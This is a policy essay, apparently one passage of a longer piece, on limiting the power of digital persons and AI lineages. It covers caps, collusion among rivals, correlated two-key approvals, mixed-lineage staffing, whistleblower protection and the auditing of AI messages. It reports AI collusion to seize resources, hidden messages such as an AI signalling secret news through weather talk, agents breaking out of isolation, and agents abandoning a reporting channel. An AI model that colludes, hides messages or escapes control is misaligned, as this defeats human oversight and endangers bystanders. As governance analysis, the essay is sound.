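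An individual cap would fit this plan well, since it helps keep the rivals equal. The rewards work against that equality by making the best informers larger. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI* (Brin, 2023) proposes that AIs which grow and behave well should reproduce by dividing into smaller ones, "by either meiosis or mitosis". In biology, mitosis produces two cells with the same genes, while meiosis shuffles the genes. If an AI split by mitosis, the two resulting organizations might go on acting as one.

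The rivals also have to be independent. Brin says rivalry is impossible if a single corporation or ruling committee controls all the rivals, and in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* he adds that accountability needs a diversity of designs and minds. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes research that reaches a similar conclusion, starting from the claim that perfect control of AI is mathematically impossible. The researchers report that AI agents can influence one another without central direction, but this does not show that the influence would be good for us.

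The obvious danger is that the rivals will make a deal. Suppose two lineages each have 10 percent of the world's resources and would have an 80 percent chance of seizing everything if they worked together. If they agreed to split the result equally, each could expect 40 percent. A bonus for informing on the other would have to be enormous to outweigh that. They could make this deal even if their aims differed, because each may prefer half the world's resources to its present tenth, whatever it plans to do with them.

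Collusion gets harder with more participants. If twenty rivals each independently had an 80 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that none of them talked would be about 1 percent. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion also gets harder as the participants' knowledge, situations and roles become more varied and more opposed, as with auditors and competitors. A skeptic can reply that very intelligent rivals wouldn't decide independently, since each could predict what the others would do. The cap weakens this reply, because capped minds would be about as bad at predicting strangers as we are, although copies of one person could still predict each other.

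Even honest rivalry may not protect bystanders. The nuclear powers have mostly avoided fighting one another directly, but they have fought wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Humans have prospered by trading with one another, while orangutans, who can't take part, have lost much of their forest. People with little to offer a society of digital persons, and no way to threaten it, might be in the orangutans' position. Brin says he doesn't know whether his plan will work.

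### Guarding weapons instead of counting minds

A group that wants to seize power must eventually act in the physical world or break into somebody's computers. A government could therefore leave groups free to think but restrict their access to weapons, laboratories that handle dangerous germs, power grids and large amounts of hardware. Such access is easier to monitor than thinking, and restricting it would leave most science unaffected. This approach would also let defenders secure a power grid before anybody is clever enough to attack it.

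Forethought lists several rules of this kind for autonomous weapons. A law could limit how much force one person can command, require weapons to stop working outside a set area, or require several people to authorize an attack.

Copies would undermine the last of these. Suppose that each of two officers has a 1 percent chance of wrongly approving an attack. If their errors are independent, both will approve it one time in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

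q<sup>2</sup> + ρq(1 − q)

where q is each officer's chance of error. With a ρ of 0.5, they both approve about one wrongful attack in 200. With perfect correlation it is one in 100, and the second officer adds nothing. A rule that requires two keys should therefore require two lineages.

Guarding access is difficult because a capable group can think of ways around it, such as persuading a guard, finding a flaw in a lock or designing a weapon from materials nobody thought to restrict. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to be isolated. Restricting computing power raises another problem, because digital persons think with it. A strict limit on how much a group may use is in effect a limit on the group itself.

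### Rules about who works there and who may complain

A human firm is safer than an army of copies partly because its employees might refuse orders or tell outsiders what it is doing. Instead of limiting size, a law could preserve these checks by requiring large organizations of digital persons to employ members from several lineages, protect those who object, and let them report to outsiders.

This targets the particular danger of copies and might have little downside. If Singer and Garzino Demo are right, a mixture makes organizations better at research, so they should want one anyway.

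The lineages have to be mixed in the right places. Suppose an illegal plan needs the cooperation of ten lineages, and each has a 90 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is about 35 percent. But if one lineage controls the weapons and the other nine run the kitchens and the payroll, the plan's chance of success goes back up to nearly 90 percent, because it needs only the first. The rule would have to apply to each unit whose help a leader needs.

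Digital employees who dissent also need unusual protection. An employer could pause one who was about to complain, or restore her to a version saved before she learned of the problem. A right to report does little for her unless she also has a right not to be paused or reverted, and a channel to the outside that the employer can't cut. Forethought recommends letting national security whistleblowers speak to Congress, and training the government's AI systems to obey the law as well as their instructions.

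The main objection is that an organization can follow such rules without becoming any safer. A leader can test twenty lineages and hire the ten most obedient. Members may stop using a reporting channel, as Avalon's agents did during training. The rules also don't cover loyal copies who have no employer. And they would require firms to consider a person's ancestry when hiring, so someone might lose a job only because too many of her copies already worked there.

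### Can we read what a group is thinking?

A defender of the individual cap could argue that it makes groups easier to watch. Under a cap, a plan too large for one human-level mind has to be spread over many, which must exchange messages to put it together. People in a corporation already communicate across what Arbital calls "verbal barriers", which handicaps them but leaves memos that an investigator can read. Without a cap, the whole plan might fit inside one mind, in patterns of activity that nobody knows how to interpret.

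Forethought argues that AI systems in government are in principle much easier to audit than human officials, because they write out their reasoning and automatically create records, which other AI systems can search for suspicious behavior.

That also weakens the contrast between a group and a single mind. If one large mind reasons in writing, an inspector can read that too. The writing may leave out what drives the mind's decisions, but an organization's memos may have the same gap. The argument that groups are easier to inspect is stronger for emulations, who think silently as we do. It requires a limit on bandwidth between minds, because if two capped minds could exchange raw patterns of brain activity, their messages would be as hard to read as thoughts.

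Minds can hide meaning in ordinary language as well. Duettmann describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI bad news about Microsoft and told it to keep the news secret, but allowed it to discuss the weather. When asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Another AI understood the hint and adjusted its advice. Copies who share a lifetime of memories could do this easily, for example by mentioning a childhood dog that means nothing to the inspector.

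The volume of messages would also make inspection difficult. A person who spent a minute on each of the 2.7 million messages from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project would need more than 22 years of full-time work to read them. Digital inspectors could go faster, but they would make mistakes. If three of the messages belonged to a plot, and the inspectors flagged all three along with one in every thousand innocent messages, someone would have to find the three among about 2,700 false alarms. A state that read everything would also need a huge organization of inspectors, and someone would have to monitor that organization too.

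The loss of privacy may be the most serious objection. Messages between digital persons include love letters, medical questions and plans for a strike. A government that read them all could identify its critics before they could join together. Forethought favors tools that keep citizens' communications private, because a state has difficulty intimidating organizers it can't see, but concedes that the same tools can shield collusion.

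Inspectors could get some of the benefit without reading everyone's mail by starting with the government, which the law exempts from its own limits. Soldiers and police officers have less claim to privacy in their official messages than citizens do at home, and their orders are the ones most likely to matter in a coup. Forethought proposes that the American government log all its use of AI, keep the logs as federal records and have software alert an oversight body to suspicious behavior. This would be hardest to arrange for the military and intelligence agencies, whose work is often secret even from the legislators who are supposed to oversee them.
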